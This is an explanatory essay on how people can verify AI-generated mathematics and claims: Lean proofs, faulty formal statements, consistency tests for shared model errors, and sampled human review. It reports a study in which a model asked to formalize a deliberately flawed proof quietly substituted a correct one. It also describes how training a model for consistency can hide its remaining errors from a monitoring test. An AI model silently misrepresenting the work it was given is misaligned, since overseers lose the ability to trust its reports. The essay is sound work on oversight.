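The length of a proof also matters much less when Lean's kernel checks it than when a person does. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took people months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Claude's Lean version has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody is likely to read all of that, but a mathematician can read the final statement, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and let the kernel check the rest.

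On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of on-off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

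Both laboratories' papers describe an algorithm whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is

2^O(n·log log n / √log n)

where O stands for "at most a constant times". Dividing the exponent by n leaves a constant times log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. For large enough n, the exponent is therefore smaller than cn, however small c is. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, notes that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound. It has (log log n)² in place of log log n, but the result still shrinks towards zero, so the weaker bound refutes the hypothesis as well.

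Nobody could have confirmed this by running the algorithm. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version in OpenAI's paper with the stated running time tries every setting of the variables unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could hold an input that large, so in any test a developer could run, the new algorithm would look no better than the old approach.

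### What the second refutation added

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the company's model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input, and describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found its algorithm the same day.

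Without a machine-checked proof, Anthropic's matching result would have been useful evidence, because two models are unlikely to make the same random slip in a long argument. They might still make the same subtle mistake if both had learned it from the same research papers, and one case isn't enough to tell how correlated their errors are. But once the Lean kernel had accepted OpenAI's proof, the formal theorem was proved, and Anthropic's result could add almost nothing to its certainty.

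According to Novaknown's comparison, Anthropic's Lean proof covers the main theorem of its paper, which has the sharper bound that OpenAI's Lean proof left out. Anthropic's work also gave people a second formal statement to compare with OpenAI's. If one laboratory had made a mistake in its statement, the two would probably have differed.

The comparison could not expose a choice that both laboratories had made. Both Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while both papers gave running times for a model of an ordinary computer, and the argument connecting the two was informal. Carlos Toledo, who was independently replicating the results, pointed this out on the day of the announcement. On 6 November, Toledo reported machine checks that closed the gap for both laboratories, although some of the connecting steps were still in ordinary prose. Claude agents wrote the machine-checked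 proofs, but whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Gaps like this are understandable because claims about running time take a lot of work to formalize. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short proof that relies on a computer being able to compare two strings of bits and combine the results quickly. This is so obvious that Fortnow didn't mention it when presenting the proof in 2025, but proving it for a formally defined machine is very complicated.

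### Checking what the formal statement means

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* illustrates this with the claim that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. The lecture's faulty version states that if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd. Lean accepts a proof of it because no number meets both conditions, and anything follows from a contradiction. Despite its name, "primes_are_odd", the theorem doesn't show that any prime is odd.

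Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) considers faulty theorem statements, rather than bugs in Lean, the main concern. Errors that models share can also return here. If one model writes a faulty statement and other models approve it, Lean's kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Similarly, every version of a program can correctly implement a faulty specification.

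Anthropic relied on review by AI models for its refutation. According to its paper, as quoted by Novaknown, AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and models also compared it with the printed proof. But Anthropic kept the file containing the formal statement short so that a person could check it.

Szeider has since read OpenAI's statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. Another volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both laboratories' statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. Toledo notes that whether the formal definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem". This reading is much less work than checking a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release of ten results in which a person checking the translation can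 read 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages.

A written proof can be wrong even when its formal version states the theorem correctly and Lean accepts it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a deliberately faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When they asked the model to translate this proof into Lean, it instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof that Lean accepted.

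Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean version needs five. They accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper's estimate is false. But anyone who wants to reuse that estimate can't rely on the Lean proof to support it.

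They also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. The argument concerns the hardest possible cases, so it doesn't show how often current models mistranslate a proof. People can't resolve every ambiguity either, but the person who wrote a theorem can say what they meant.

### Consistency tests

Many claims have neither a test to run nor a formal proof, but a developer can still check whether a model contradicts itself. A model that accepts both a claim and its opposite is wrong about one of them. If two models both accept the same claim and its opposite, the developer can tell that they have accepted the same false claim without knowing which one is false.

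Gorbett and colleagues, whose study also found little benefit from pairing different model families, use this to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. They give two models many pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger, and ask about each claim separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true. The consistency floor is

CF = pairs in which both models accept both claims / all pairs

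Each pair contains one false claim, so the floor has the same denominator as the false-agreement rate, FA, and can't exceed it.

In their example, the models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them, so FA is 10%. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so CF is 6%. An observer can identify these six shared errors without an answer key, because the two claims in a pair can't both be true. In the other four, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the researchers call a flip. For instance, both say that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it isn't smaller. An observer who knew nothing about numbers couldn't tell this from two models agreeing on the truth.

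Collecting more verdicts of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because the verdicts alone can't show whether they are correct. A set of verdicts that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two would look the same if that were true.

Training a model to be consistent can hide more of its errors. Suppose developers train the two models in the example never to accept both claims in a pair. In three of the six pairs where they used to contradict themselves, both models now choose the true claim, and in the other three both choose the false one.

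| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which both models accept both claims | 6 | 0 |
| Pairs in which both accept only the false claim | 4 | 7 |
| False agreement | 10% | 7% |
| Consistency floor | 6% | 0% |

The models make fewer shared errors after training, but the consistency test no longer detects any of those that remain. A developer who saw only the test's lower bound on shared errors, which is now zero, might think the models had stopped making them.

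The measurements show a similar effect. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, on either one or both claims from each pair. When the probes were trained on one claim, the floor exposed 20% to 98% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset and the kind of probe. Training on both claims encourages the probes to give opposite verdicts, and the floor then exposed 5% to 77%.

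When the researchers used the models' text answers instead, the floor at first exposed 71% to 98% of the false agreement. Much of this came from the models' tendency to answer "Yes" to everything, which produces many contradictions. Correcting for that tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%.

They also calculated how often a claim that both models accept is false. With the corrected text answers, the typical rate for a pair of models was between 8% and 37% on three of the datasets, while contradictions alone established a floor of 2% to 11%. The floor is therefore a useful warning when it is high but offers little reassurance when it is low.

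The method depends on the claims in each pair being proper opposites. If a model generates the pairs and both claims in one happen to be true, accepting both is correct but would be counted as a shared error. Opposites are easy to write for a comparison between two numbers but harder for a film review, because a review that isn't clearly positive may not be clearly negative either. People would probably need to inspect some of the pairs before relying on the result.

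### Human checks on samples

People can't check everything that models produce, so developers have to choose a sample. To find as many errors as possible, they can start with the outputs most likely to be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to rank the claims that both probes had accepted. Between 31% and 48% of the claims in its top tenth were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. On the simple factual statements, someone who checked the top tenth would have found 77.8% of the false claims that both probes had accepted.

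The classifier learned from claims with known answers, and it worked much less well on kinds of claim it had not seen. A probe trained only to recognize true statements, not shared errors, ranked the claims better. As with code reviewers, accuracy seems to have mattered more than a special method for finding errors that two models both miss.

Measuring how common errors are overall requires a random sample, because a ranked sample deliberately includes too many of them. If a person checks n random outputs and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. (At an error rate of 3/n, the chance of finding none is about e⁻³, or 5%.) Showing that fewer than 1% of outputs are wrong therefore takes about 300 checks with no errors.

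The contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI's CriticGPT study spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece. At that speed, 300 checks would take 250 hours. The contractors also missed many bugs. If a reviewer notices only half of the faulty outputs, the same conclusion would require about 600 checks. Checking a sample also doesn't find the errors outside it, so a developer who finds a high error rate still has to look for the rest.

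Specialist review can take much more work. The SWE-bench Verified audit needed at least 828 reviews, six for each of the 138 problems. OpenAI recruited the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to examine its written proof concerning the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. Novaknown reports that they had not issued a report a month later. The theorem is machine-checked, so it doesn't depend on their work, but people will need that work to understand and build on the argument. Other researchers have made this easier by publishing simpler proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another that appeared about a month after the announcement.

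Human judgement is the only outside evidence of what people need or meant. Software can confirm that the links in a research report work, but a reader has to decide whether the report answers the question. A physician may have to judge whether a medical answer suits a particular patient, since a model can satisfy every item on a rubric and still give worse advice. The billing program with the ambiguous late-fee rule could pass every test based on its specification, so someone who knows how the company charges customers has to look at a bill and notice that the fee came too early.
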